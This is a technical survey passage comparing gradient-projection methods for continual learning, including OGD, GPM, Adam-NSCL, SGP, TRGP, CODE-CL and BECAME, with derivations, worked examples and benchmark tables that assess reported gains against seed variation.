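In a deep network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues store these gradients for old examples and keep later updates perpendicular to them.

When an old task ends, the method takes a sample of its examples and calculates, for each one, the gradient of the score for the correct class. It then subtracts from each gradient its components along those already in storage (the Gram–Schmidt procedure), which leaves a set of perpendicular directions $v_i$. With these scaled to length one, each loss gradient $g$ on the next task becomes

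$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_i (g^{\top}v_i)\,v_i.$$

The method stores gradients of the score because gradients of the loss carry too little information about the examples worth protecting, those the network has learned well. The loss gradient is the score gradient times the error, and the error is close to zero on those examples.

To first order, a small step along $-\tilde{g}$ never raises the new task's loss, because $g^{\top}\tilde{g} = \|\tilde{g}\|^2$ cannot be negative. This product is zero when the new gradient lies entirely in the protected subspace.

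Full protection would require storing one gradient for every class score on every old example. Farajtabar and colleagues kept only the gradient for the correct class, for 200 examples per task, and found that storing more brought diminishing returns. Each gradient has one number per network weight, so a small network with 89,400 weights, of the kind often used for permuted MNIST, would still need 179 million stored numbers after ten tasks. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that computation grows in the same way, since every training step compares the new gradient with all the stored ones. Doan and colleagues reduce the storage by keeping only the main directions of the gradients, a variant they call PCA-OGD.

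The stored gradients are also accurate only near the weights at which the method calculated them. Farajtabar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and found that larger rates made the method worse. This method and every other one they tried failed when the tasks were very dissimilar, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

### When the method provably prevents forgetting

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that training on later tasks does not change the network's output on an old training example if the neural tangent kernel stays constant and the method has stored that example's gradient.

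When the kernel is constant, the network acts as a linear model, so an update perpendicular to an old example's gradient does not change the output on that example. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) covers linear regression, where the kernel is always constant.

Their second theorem concerns old data the network has not seen. It gives an upper limit on the expected loss for every earlier task. The limit for plain training contains an extra term for forgetting, which orthogonal gradient descent removes. Both limits also contain a term that grows with each task's dissimilarity to what the network already knows:

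$$S_\tau = \tilde{y}_\tau^{\top}(K_\tau + \lambda I)^{-1}\tilde{y}_\tau.$$

Here $\tilde{y}_\tau$ is what the network still has to learn when task $\tau$ begins, $K_\tau$ holds the kernel values among the task's examples after projection, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights. In the two-weight example with no penalty, $\tilde{y}$ is $-\cos\theta$ and $K$ is $\sin^2\theta$, so $S$ is $\cot^2\theta$, the square of the required step. The guarantee therefore weakens when projection removes most of a task's gradient. It also weakens as the sequence gets longer, because these terms add up over tasks.

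Neither condition holds in practice, so Bennani and colleagues tested how much each mattered. A variant called OGD+ keeps some old examples and uses them to recalculate the gradients after every task. This cut average forgetting from 9.7 to 6.0 points on permuted MNIST and from 17.8 to 8.6 on rotated MNIST, so outdated gradients caused much of the forgetting there. But one of the original method's main attractions is that it doesn't need to keep old examples, and OGD+ does.

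On Split CIFAR-100 and on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, recalculating made no difference. Bennani and colleagues explain this by network size, since the gradients of larger networks change less. Their networks had 28 weights per training example on CIFAR-100 and 1,166 on CUB-200, but only 2 on MNIST. Orthogonal gradient descent still forgot 21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13 on CUB-200. If the gradients barely changed, the likely cause is limited memory, because the theorem protects only the stored examples. On CUB-200, the benchmark that best fits the constant-kernel assumption, the method scored 57.9%, while three weight-penalty methods (EWC, synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses) scored between 61% and 63%.

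### Orthogonal weight modification

In a single layer, each weight update is a combination of the layer's inputs, so protecting the inputs protects the outputs. Storing directions in a layer's input space takes far less memory than storing gradients for the whole network. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, put the old inputs to a layer in the columns of a matrix $A$ and multiply every later update by

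$$P = I - A(A^{\top}A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^{\top}.$$

$P$ is an exact orthogonal projection when $\alpha = 0$ and the columns are linearly independent. A small positive $\alpha$ keeps the matrix inverse stable but lets part of the harmful update through. For a single old input with norm 1, $P$ shrinks the update along that input to $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of its size, or about 9% when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

The method does not have to store $A$, because it can update $P$ with each new input $x$:

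$$P \leftarrow P - \frac{Pxx^{\top}P}{\alpha + x^{\top}Px}.$$

To save time, Zeng and colleagues use the average input of each training batch for $x$. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports that the method's derivation has a problem and that a corrected version is significantly more accurate.

In the original experiments, Zeng and colleagues passed ImageNet photographs through a frozen, pretrained network and used projected updates to train a classifier on one class at a time. After all 1,000 classes, its accuracy was 75.2%, against 78.3% for joint training and 4.3% for plain sequential training. On 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, accuracy was 93.5% with projection, 97.5% with joint training and 35.9% with plain sequential training.

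These are class-incremental tests, in which weight penalties usually fail. But the frozen features made them much easier, especially because the feature extractors had already been trained on the same classes. In a harder version, the extractor was trained on only 500 of the characters, and the classifier still learned the other 3,255 with nearly 80% accuracy.

The classifier was also a single layer trained with squared error. For such a layer, the method is equivalent to the recursive least squares algorithm when it processes one example at a time with a particular step size. That algorithm finds the same solution as joint training with a small penalty on the weights, without revisiting old data. This helps explain the close match with joint training, which does not carry over to deep networks. When Saha and colleagues trained a whole convolutional network with orthogonal weight modification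 on CIFAR-100, it lost 30 points of accuracy on earlier tasks.

With projection, a network cannot learn a new answer to an old input, as the two-weight example showed at 0 degrees. Zeng and colleagues get around this by giving the network a signal that identifies the task. An added layer uses this signal to multiply each of its units by a number that depends on the task, so the same photograph produces a different vector for each task. With this layer, one classifier learned to answer 40 questions about the same set of faces, one after another, almost as accurately as 40 separate classifiers.

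### Gradient projection memory

Gradient projection memory (GPM) also protects a layer's inputs, but it keeps only their most important directions. Saha and colleagues store these directions in a separate memory matrix $M$ for each layer, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train on the first task without restrictions.
2. Pass a small random sample of the task's training examples through the network, and put the inputs that each layer receives into the columns of a matrix $R$.
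3. Take the SVD of $R$. Keep the smallest number $k$ of leading directions that reaches a chosen share $\epsilon$ of the total energy, meaning the sum of the squared singular values:
$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; \epsilon\sum_i \sigma_i^2.$$
Store these directions in $M$.
4. During the next task, replace each layer's gradient $G$ with $G - GMM^{\top}$ before every update.
5. When that task ends, build a new $R$ from its examples and remove what the memory already covers: $\hat{R} = R - MM^{\top}R$.
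6. Take the SVD of $\hat{R}$ and add its leading directions to $M$ until the old and new directions together hold the share $\epsilon$ of the energy in $R$. Return to step 4.

Suppose a second task's inputs have a total energy of 100, the memory already covers 80 of it, and the threshold is 95%. If the squared singular values of the remainder are 12, 5 and 3, adding the first direction raises the covered energy to 92, and adding the second raises it to 97. That passes the threshold, so the memory grows by two directions.

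In a convolutional layer, each patch that the filters cover counts as a separate input. If every task has its own output head, the heads need no protection, because training on later tasks doesn't change them.

In one run of ten permuted MNIST tasks, GPM stored 731 directions across three layers, or about 445,000 numbers. Orthogonal gradient descent would need to store roughly 400 times as many numbers for the same network.

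### Why old outputs stay fixed, and how interference gets back in

Let $W$ be a layer's weights at the end of the old task and $\Delta W$ the sum of all later updates. Each update has the form $G(I - MM^{\top})$, so the sum does too. If an old input $x$ lies in the protected subspace, then $x = Mc$ for some vector $c$, and

$$(I - MM^{\top})Mc = Mc - M(M^{\top}M)c = 0,$$

because $M^{\top}M$ is the identity. It follows that $\Delta W x = 0$ and $(W + \Delta W)x = Wx$. If the first layer's outputs on old examples don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

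This guarantee requires that nothing else in the network changes, so Saha and colleagues used no bias terms and trained the normalisation layers' parameters only on the first task. Unlike the guarantee for orthogonal gradient descent, it does not require small steps or a constant kernel.

The guarantee is only approximate when the threshold is below 100%, because later tasks can move the weights any distance along the directions that GPM leaves out. In the two-weight example, an old input at 5 degrees to $(1, 0)$ has 99.2% of its squared length along the protected direction, so a 99% threshold counts it as covered. Learning the new task at 60 degrees changes the output on the old input by only 0.05. If the new task is at 10 degrees instead, the step is ten times longer and the output changes by 0.49. A small gap in the memory therefore matters most when a new task closely resembles an old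 one but needs different answers.

The threshold also applies to a task's inputs as a whole, so it can leave rare inputs unprotected. If 99 old inputs equal $(1, 0)$ and one equals $(0, 1)$, the first direction holds 99% of the energy, so a 97% threshold keeps only that direction and gives the last input no protection. The sample may also miss such inputs, since GPM used only 125 images per task on CIFAR-100. Small changes in early layers also make the directions stored for later layers outdated.

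Saha and colleagues measured the leftover interference, $\Delta W x$, on CIFAR-100. Raising the threshold brought the interference closer to zero, reduced forgetting and raised accuracy. But a higher threshold also protects more directions, which eventually makes new tasks harder to learn.

### Working in the null space: Adam-NSCL

Instead of listing the directions to avoid, a method can list the ones that remain free. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, do this with a method called Adam-NSCL. For each layer, it keeps the average of $xx^{\top}$ over all old inputs, and updates the average after each task $t$:

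$$\bar{C}_t = \frac{\bar{n}_{t-1}}{\bar{n}_t}\,\bar{C}_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{\bar{n}_t}\,C_t,$$

where $C_t$ is the new task's own average, $n_t$ its number of examples, and $\bar{n}_t$ the number seen so far. This matrix has the same null space as the full set of old inputs, but its size does not depend on how many inputs or tasks there have been.

Real activations rarely leave any direction unused. Adam-NSCL therefore takes the directions whose singular values are at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one, puts them in a matrix $U_2$, and multiplies each update by $U_2U_2^{\top}$. Wang and colleagues checked whether this was reasonable in a pretrained ResNet-18 with the multiple set to 50, and found that the selected directions held less than 5% of the sum of the singular values in every layer.

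This projection strictly avoids interference only when the null space is exact, although Li and colleagues describe it as doing so without that condition. Because it pools all the tasks in one average, a direction that matters to only one task contributes less and less as other tasks arrive. GPM avoids this problem by applying its threshold to each task separately and never dropping a direction.

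The method projects the update after the Adam optimiser computes it, because Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight and could turn an already projected gradient back towards protected directions.

*Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) lists its results beside those of EWC.

| | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | TinyImageNet, 25 tasks |
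|---|---|---|---|
| EWC: accuracy (BWT) | 70.77% (−2.83) | 71.66% (−3.72) | 52.33% (−6.71) |
| Adam-NSCL: accuracy (BWT) | 75.03% (−2.98) | 75.59% (−3.66) | 59.10% (−7.19) |

Adam-NSCL finished four to seven points ahead of EWC with about the same amount of forgetting, so its advantage came from learning each task better. This fits the earlier point that EWC's diagonal penalty also discourages harmless weight changes.

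### Building the restriction into the weights: NESS

Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, build the restriction into the weights themselves. Their method, NESS, writes each layer's change for a new task as

$$\Delta W = UV.$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions in which old inputs have small singular values, and they stay fixed. Only $V$ trains, starting from zero. At the end of the task, the method adds $UV$ to the layer's weights. (Here the layer computes $x^{\top}W$, so $U$ acts on the input side.)

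With plain gradient descent, training $V$ is the same as projecting the gradient. If $G$ is the gradient for $W$, the gradient for $V$ is $U^{\top}G$, so a step on $V$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,UU^{\top}G$. The two methods can differ with other optimisers, but $UV$ stays in the chosen subspace whatever Adam or momentum does to $V$.

NESS counts a singular value as small if it is at most $\epsilon_1\|I\|_F$, where the matrix $I$ holds all the old inputs to the layer and $\|I\|_F$ is the square root of its total energy. Pham and colleagues show that the change in the layer's output on any old input then satisfies

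$$\|x^{\top}\Delta W\| \le \epsilon_1\,\|I\|_F\,\|V\|,$$

and they use weight decay to keep $V$ small.

This limit weakens as the number of inputs grows, because $\|I\|_F$ grows with it. For a million inputs of length one, $\|I\|_F$ is 1,000, and with the paper's usual $\epsilon_1$ of 0.001 the limit is $\|V\|$, which would hold even without choosing the directions carefully. A convolutional layer can easily have a million inputs, since every image contributes many patches. The same reasoning gives a useful limit on the typical change, which for such inputs is at most about $0.001\,\|V\|$, where $\|V\|$ now combines all of the matrix's entries. As with GPM, the method protects old inputs well on average but may not protect a rare one.

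Pham and colleagues also reran GPM, with five random seeds for each method.

| | CIFAR-100 | 5-Datasets | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM: accuracy (BWT) | 71.63% (−0.28) | 90.61% (−1.17) | 63.56% (−1.39) |
| NESS with momentum: accuracy (BWT) | 72.46% (0.03) | 90.20% (−0.58) | 63.72% (0.41) |

NESS forgot slightly less and was about equally accurate, while some methods that relax the projection reached 75–76% on CIFAR-100. NESS also needs a pass over the inputs of earlier tasks to find its directions, which continual learning usually rules out. A running average like Adam-NSCL's could avoid this, but it would rely on inputs recorded before the network changed. The threshold also needs tuning. If it is too high, the network forgets almost as much as with plain training, and if it is too low, the network has trouble learning new tasks.

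### The 2021 GPM experiments

Saha and colleagues compared GPM with other methods on the four standard image benchmarks, using five runs per method. For permuted MNIST, they used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. For the other three, they used convolutional networks in the task-incremental setting, where the network receives the task label with each test image.

The comparison included HAT, which uses masks to reserve units for each task, as well as experience replay and A-GEM, which store old examples. A-GEM uses its stored examples to calculate a gradient for the old tasks, and projects the new gradient only when the two conflict. Experience replay and A-GEM were both given about as much memory as the most GPM could use.

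| Accuracy (BWT in points) | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 5-Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradient descent | 82.56% (−14) | – | – | – |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 90.71% (−1) | 50.94% (−30) | – | – |
| EWC | 89.97% (−4) | 68.80% (−2) | 52.01% (−12) | 88.64% (−4) |
| HAT | – | 72.06% (0) | 59.78% (−3) | 91.32% (−1) |
| A-GEM | 83.56% (−14) | 63.98% (−15) | 57.24% (−12) | 84.04% (−12) |
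| Experience replay | 87.24% (−11) | 71.73% (−6) | 58.94% (−7) | 88.31% (−4) |
| GPM | 93.91% (−3) | 72.48% (0) | 60.41% (0) | 91.22% (−1) |
| Joint training | 96.70% | 79.58% | 69.46% | 91.54% |

GPM clearly beat EWC on all four benchmarks. Its lead over HAT on CIFAR-100 was only 0.4 points, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, so the two were effectively tied. GPM also trained faster than EWC on CIFAR-100, taking 770 seconds in total compared with 1,352, because it calculates its projection only once per task.

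Learning accuracy, calculated from ACC and BWT, helps explain the gaps. On permuted MNIST, it was about 96.6% for GPM and 93.6% for EWC, so roughly three points of GPM's four-point lead came from learning new tasks better. On miniImageNet, EWC learned the tasks better than GPM (about 63% versus 60%) but then forgot much of what it had learned.

GPM's stability on CIFAR-100 came with lower accuracy on new tasks. Replay learned each task to about 77% accuracy and then lost some of that, while GPM learned to about 72% and kept it. Joint training still finished seven points above GPM. Since GPM had no forgetting left to remove, it could improve further only by learning new tasks better.

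The low score for orthogonal gradient descent conflicts with the method's original paper. On five permuted MNIST tasks, Farajtabar and colleagues reported scores that average 88.4% for their method and 80.6% for EWC. Plain training averaged 79.6%, so EWC barely helped in that test, probably because it was poorly tuned. Saha and colleagues used ten tasks and different settings, and found EWC seven points ahead. Bennani and colleagues used fifteen tasks and again found orthogonal gradient descent ahead, by 85.0% to 80.9%. The ranking of these two methods depends on how well each was tuned.

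GPM did surprisingly well in a small class-incremental test where the network learned the MNIST digits one at a time. It scored 70.7%. An earlier paper reported 10.0% for EWC, 59.6% for a method that replays generated images and 81.8% for an improved version of that method. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and gradient projection helped little in Lesort and colleagues' harder shared-head test. Saha and colleagues themselves believe that good results in this setting require some replay.

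### Running out of free directions

GPM never removes a direction from its memory, so the space for new learning can only shrink. In one permuted MNIST run, the number of stored directions shows how quickly a layer can fill up.

| After task | First layer (784 directions) | Second layer (100) | Output layer (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 60 | 41 |
| 3 | 222 | 93 | 71 |
| 6 | 390 | 100 | 84 |
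| 10 | 543 | 100 | 88 |

The second layer had no free directions left after six tasks, so its weights could not change during the last four. The network kept learning because the other two layers still had some.

Dissimilar tasks use up the gradient space faster. On the 5-Datasets benchmark, 78% of the space was constrained after five tasks. MiniImageNet took twenty tasks to reach 76%, in the same type of network but with a somewhat higher threshold. These percentages cover the whole network and give wide layers more weight, so a narrow layer may fill up long before the overall percentage nears 100%. Saha and colleagues accept that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of such tasks this way.

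Learning can become difficult even earlier, because a free direction is useful only if the new task's inputs have a substantial component along it. When most of the inputs' energy lies in the protected subspace, a solution exists but is far away and slow to reach, as in the two-weight model at 10 degrees. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, note that orthogonal projection works poorly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily. Projection also prevents training on a new task from improving the answers on an old one, because it blocks helpful changes along with harmful ones.

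Zeng and colleagues measure a layer's remaining capacity by the rank of its projector, which falls with every new independent input. Once that capacity runs out, they suggest either raising $\alpha$, which allows some forgetting, or adding layers. A network can also use less capacity if related tasks share some of the protected directions.

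## Letting tasks share protected directions

Strict projection hinders new learning most when tasks are related, because related tasks tend to need the same directions. *TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example in which the new task has the same labels as the old one, but every input has its sign reversed. For a single layer with weights $W$, the perfect solution is $-W$. But the new inputs span exactly the protected subspace, so projection removes the whole gradient and the layer learns nothing.

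Some methods weaken the protection, which allows a little forgetting. Others leave the old weights unchanged and add a small correction for each new task, which the network applies only when it performs that task.

### Weakening the protection: SGP

Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, keep GPM's matrix $M$ of protected directions but give each direction $i$ a protection strength $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. With these strengths on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, the strict update and the scaled one (SGP) are

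$$G_{\text{GPM}} = G - G\,MM^{\top}, \qquad G_{\text{SGP}} = G - G\,M\Lambda M^{\top}.$$

SGP multiplies the part of the gradient along each protected direction by $1-\lambda_i$ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a gradient might have a component of 3 along a protected direction and 4 along a free one. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 0.1, assuming that the old task's loss is at its minimum and has a curvature of 1 along the protected direction.

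| Protection strength | Gradient used | Estimated fall in new loss | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPM) | (0, 4) | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 4) | 2.05 | 0.011 |
| 0 (plain training) | (3, 4) | 2.50 | 0.045 |

At half strength, the new task gets half the extra benefit and the old task takes a quarter of the damage, because damage grows with the square of the movement.

This good exchange rate doesn't last over many steps, since scaling slows movement along a protected direction but sets no limit on it. In the earlier two-weight example, training to convergence with strength $\lambda$ leaves an error on the old input of

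$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\cos^2\theta}{(1-\lambda)\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta}.$$

When the inputs are 60 degrees apart, a protection strength of 0.5 cuts the old task's error from 0.25 to 0.14. At 10 degrees, the same strength only cuts the error from 0.97 to 0.94, and even a strength of 0.99 leaves it at 0.24. SGP therefore depends on setting the strength very close to 1 for the most important directions.

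It sets the strengths from the singular values of the old inputs:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{(\alpha+1)\,\sigma_i}{\alpha\,\sigma_i + \sigma_{\max}}.$$

The strongest direction always gets full protection. For singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the protection strengths are 1, 0.83 and 0.55 with $\alpha = 10$, and 1, 0.46 and 0.18 with $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ grows, every strength approaches 1 and SGP becomes GPM. When a later task uses a stored direction, SGP adds that task's strength to the old one, up to a maximum of 1. After twenty miniImageNet tasks, only about 18% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier had full protection.

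SGP stores one extra number per direction, which takes about 0.1% more memory than GPM, and it took up to 17% longer to train. Saha and Roy report an accuracy of 76.05% on Split CIFAR-100, compared with GPM's published 72.48%, but they used a learning rate five times as high as GPM's. At equal learning rates, SGP beat GPM by 2.4 points on miniImageNet and by 1.3 points on twenty CIFAR-100 tasks, each with five related classes. On six Atari games learned in sequence, SGP collected 12% more total reward than GPM, averaged over three random seeds.

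### Reusing old weights without changing them: TRGP

Trust region gradient projection (TRGP) keeps the strict projection for the shared weights. For each new task, it also learns to rescale the effect of the old weights.

Before training on the new task, TRGP calculates the gradient for one batch and projects it onto each old task's subspace, layer by layer. If the projection keeps at least half of the gradient's length, the old task counts as related. The two most closely related tasks form the layer's "trust region". For each of them, TRGP learns a small square matrix $Q_j$ and uses the effective weights

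$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + \sum_j W B_j (Q_j - I) B_j^{\top},$$

where the columns of $B_j$ are the directions that old task $j$ uses. In the reversed-sign example, $Q = -I$ gives exactly the weights the new task needs. The old task continues to use $W$, so it forgets nothing. This also works for two tasks that need different answers to the same input, which strict projection cannot handle.

The scaling can only recombine responses that the old weights already produce, so if those weights give zero along a protected direction, no choice of $Q$ will change that. TRGP must also store every task's directions and scaling matrices, and it needs the task label at test time to apply the right ones. These matrices are extra trained parameters that accumulate with each task, although Lin and colleagues classify TRGP as a fixed-capacity method.

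Choosing related tasks separately for each layer gave 74.46% accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, compared with 73.25% when all layers had to use the same tasks. The choices on 5-Datasets look sensible, since for Fashion-MNIST the method chose MNIST or notMNIST in almost every layer and rarely chose the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

### Seeking updates that help old tasks: CUBER

CUBER, from *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (2022), extends TRGP to improve performance on old tasks as well as protect it. *CODE-CL* (Apolinario, Choudhary and Roy, 2024) reports that CUBER stores gradient information for each old task and compares it with the new task's gradients. If the two point in similar directions, a small step on the new task should also lower the old task's loss. In that case, CUBER relaxes the projection and adds a loss term that encourages such steps.

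The stored gradients take up a lot of memory, on the order of $TN^2$ numbers for a layer with $N$ inputs and $T$ tasks, or ten million for ten tasks and a thousand inputs. They may also help little, because the loss gradient of a well-learned task is close to zero.

### Graded subspaces: CODE-CL

GPM has to decide whether each direction is protected or free. CODE-CL instead uses a conceptor, a matrix that gives every direction a strength between 0 and 1. If $R$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over a layer's old inputs, the conceptor is

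$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1},$$

and the update becomes $G - GC$. A direction along which the inputs have an average squared size of $r$ gets the strength $r/(r + \alpha^{-2})$. With $\alpha = 6$, the value used on CIFAR-100, this is 0.97 for $r = 1$ and 0.26 for $r = 0.01$. The parameter $\alpha$, called the aperture, plays a similar role to SGP's $\alpha$, and raising it reduces forgetting but leaves less freedom to learn.

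The projector in orthogonal weight modification, an older method, has the same form as this formula, with a small constant in place of $\alpha^{-2}$. CODE-CL combines the conceptors of successive tasks with a logical "or", which amounts to adding their $R$ matrices, so protection can only increase.

CODE-CL also borrows TRGP's idea of a correction for each task, but it applies the correction to individual directions. A logical "and" of the old conceptor and one computed from the new inputs identifies directions that both use. If the overlap is large enough, CODE-CL takes the 80 strongest shared directions, $U$, and trains a matrix $S$ in

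$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + W U S\, U^{\top}.$$

It stores $U$ and $S$ for each task. On Split CIFAR-100, it used about half as much GPU memory as TRGP or CUBER and ran about three times as fast as CUBER.

### Merging two solutions: BECAME

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BECAME*, relax the restriction after training instead of during it. They first train on the new task with projection, which gives weights $\theta_P$ that do little harm to old tasks. They then continue training without any restriction until they reach weights $\theta_U$ that suit the new task better. The final weights lie on the straight line between the two:

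$$\theta = (1-\mu)\,\theta_P + \mu\,\theta_U, \qquad \mu = \frac{\Delta^{\top}F_{\text{new}}\Delta}{\Delta^{\top}(F_{\text{new}} + F_{\text{old}})\Delta}.$$

Here $\Delta = \theta_U - \theta_P$, $F_{\text{new}}$ is the Fisher information for the new task, and $F_{\text{old}}$ is its sum over the old tasks.

The formula follows from the quadratic estimate of forgetting. If the new task's curvature term $\Delta^{\top}F_{\text{new}}\Delta$ is $a$ and the old tasks' term is $b$, the total extra loss along the line is about $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mu)^2a + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2b$, which is smallest at $\mu = a/(a+b)$. With $a = 4$ and $b = 12$, the minimum is a quarter of the way from the projected solution to the unrestricted one. The extra loss there is 1.5, compared with 2 at the projected solution and 6 at the unrestricted one.

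BECAME can use the diagonal approximation of the Fisher information, which ignores how changes to different weights can cancel out. This may put the merged weights at the wrong point on the line, but it cannot change the line's direction.

If all tasks had equal curvature along the line, $\mu$ would be $1/t$ for the $t$-th task. Merging with $\mu = 1/t$ accounted for 2.9 of the 3.2 points that BECAME added to GPM on Split CIFAR-100, and 2.2 of the 3.7 it added on miniImageNet. Most of the benefit therefore comes from merging itself, although the curvature estimate seems to help somewhat on miniImageNet.

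### Deciding when to share

Störk's method fully protects the directions of some old tasks and lets the new task share those of others. It measures the overlap between two tasks' subspaces as the average squared cosine of their principal angles. For example, two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. If the overlap is below a threshold, the method projects the new task's updates away from the old task's directions. Otherwise, it skips this projection.

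Störk calls this a signed gate because it is meant to share directions where the tasks agree and separate those where they conflict. But the default algorithm measures only the overlap between the tasks' inputs, which has no sign and does not show whether the tasks need the same answers. Two tasks that require opposite answers to identical inputs have an overlap of 1, so the gate would let the new task overwrite the old one. High overlap is a safer sign of agreement when tasks use the same labels.

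The method did best on a benchmark of this kind, in which five tasks each rotate the same ten digits by a different angle. With a frozen random feature layer, it reached 77.1%, compared with 68.4% for strict projection, 71.4% for plain training and 79.5% for replay. Störk used a frozen vision transformer on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. There, the gate scored 78.8% and strict projection 78.1%, a difference that was consistent across five seeds, but plain training scored higher than both, at 79.5%.

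On Split CIFAR-100 with the same transformer, no two tasks were similar enough to cross the threshold, so the gate gave the same results as strict projection. Störk reports that the gain over projection rises with the share of task pairs above the threshold, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across six benchmarks. Three of the six had no such pairs, so the gate had to match projection on them, and the trend depends on the other three.

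*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* makes a similar decision at every training step. It compares the new gradient with a random sample of stored ones and finds the highest cosine similarity. The method accepts the update unchanged if this similarity is high, projects it if moderate, and discards it if low. A gradient that closely matches one stored gradient may still conflict with another. On Split MNIST, the method used 154 MB for stored gradients, compared with 1,442 MB for orthogonal gradient descent. But it was less accurate than orthogonal gradient descent on both CIFAR benchmarks at every threshold tested, and the experiments did not include GPM or the methods that relax it.

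### Are the gains larger than seed variation?

Apolinario and colleagues ran GPM and four of its successors five times each on the three main benchmarks. They used a five-layer AlexNet for Split CIFAR-100 and a reduced ResNet-18 for the other two, with a separate head for each task. The table gives accuracy with its standard deviation, followed by BWT in points.

| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | 5-Datasets | miniImageNet | Stored in addition to GPM's directions |
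|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 72.06 ± 0.29 (−0.2) | 90.70 ± 0.45 (−1.0) | 66.26 ± 1.18 (−0.9) | – |
| TRGP | 75.24 ± 0.29 (−0.1) | 92.81 ± 0.54 (−0.1) | 65.08 ± 0.94 (−0.5) | Directions and scaling matrices for each task |
| CUBER | 75.30 ± 0.43 (0.1) | 92.77 ± 0.60 (0.0) | 64.25 ± 0.75 (−0.7) | The same as TRGP, plus gradients for each task |
| SGP | 75.69 ± 0.38 (−1.4) | 90.42 ± 0.66 (−1.6) | 68.50 ± 2.09 (−2.0) | One number per direction |
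| CODE-CL | 77.21 ± 0.32 (−1.1) | 93.51 ± 0.13 (−0.1) | 71.16 ± 0.32 (−1.1) | Full conceptor; up to 80 directions and a matrix for each task |

Li and colleagues ran the same types of network with five seeds, with and without BECAME's merging step. They did not test 5-Datasets.

| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | With BECAME | miniImageNet | With BECAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 71.81 ± 0.10 (−0.1) | 75.05 ± 0.27 (0.0) | 63.90 ± 1.05 (−1.3) | 67.62 ± 1.40 (0.9) |
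| TRGP | 75.01 ± 0.63 (0.0) | 75.87 ± 0.43 (−0.8) | 62.68 ± 2.49 (−1.0) | 65.09 ± 1.81 (−0.7) |
| SGP | 74.97 ± 0.31 (−1.0) | 76.74 ± 0.36 (−1.4) | 66.99 ± 2.33 (−2.5) | 70.06 ± 2.12 (−0.3) |

BECAME stores a Fisher value for each weight. On miniImageNet, adding it to GPM raised GPU memory use from 347 to 376 MB and training time by about a third. TRGP used 1,854 MB.

On Split CIFAR-100, TRGP, CUBER and SGP improve on GPM by three to five points, several times the variation between seeds. Two research groups found almost the same advantage for TRGP and SGP. The differences among the three methods are too small to rank them.

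The results on miniImageNet are less consistent. Lin and colleagues reported that TRGP beat GPM by 1.4 points, but they trained for up to 100 epochs per task, while GPM's published score came from training for 10. In both later comparisons, TRGP scored about 1.2 points below GPM, a difference within seed variation. SGP's lead of two to three points appeared in all three comparisons and is probably real, although its scores varied a lot between seeds. The gains from CODE-CL and from adding BECAME to GPM are clearer.

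Apolinario and colleagues also write that CODE-CL outperformed joint training on miniImageNet. But they took their joint-training score of 69.46% from the original GPM paper, and Li and colleagues got 77.78% when they ran joint training themselves.

On 5-Datasets, where the tasks differ most, SGP was no more accurate than GPM and forgot slightly more. TRGP beat GPM by about two points in both its original paper and the later comparison. In the original paper, TRGP learned the first task, CIFAR-10, to 80.9%, while GPM reached 78.3%. Neither method restricts or shares anything during the first task, so that difference must have another cause. This first-task difference accounts for about half a point of TRGP's two-point lead in learning accuracy.

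### Better transfer or looser protection?

Most of these papers attribute their gains to forward transfer, meaning that old tasks help the network learn new ones. They measure it by subtracting GPM's learning accuracy from that of the new method. But GPM's restrictions limit how well it learns new tasks, so any method with looser restrictions could score well without any help from old tasks.

Learning accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, calculated from the first table, was about 72% for GPM, 75% for TRGP and CUBER, 77% for SGP and 78% for CODE-CL. (These figures put CODE-CL 6.0 points ahead of GPM, but the CODE-CL paper's transfer table gives a lead of 3.9.) Replay, which doesn't project its updates, also reached about 77% in the 2021 GPM experiments. SGP therefore learns new tasks about as well as a network with no projection and forgets about a point more than GPM, so looser protection is enough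 to explain its gain over GPM.

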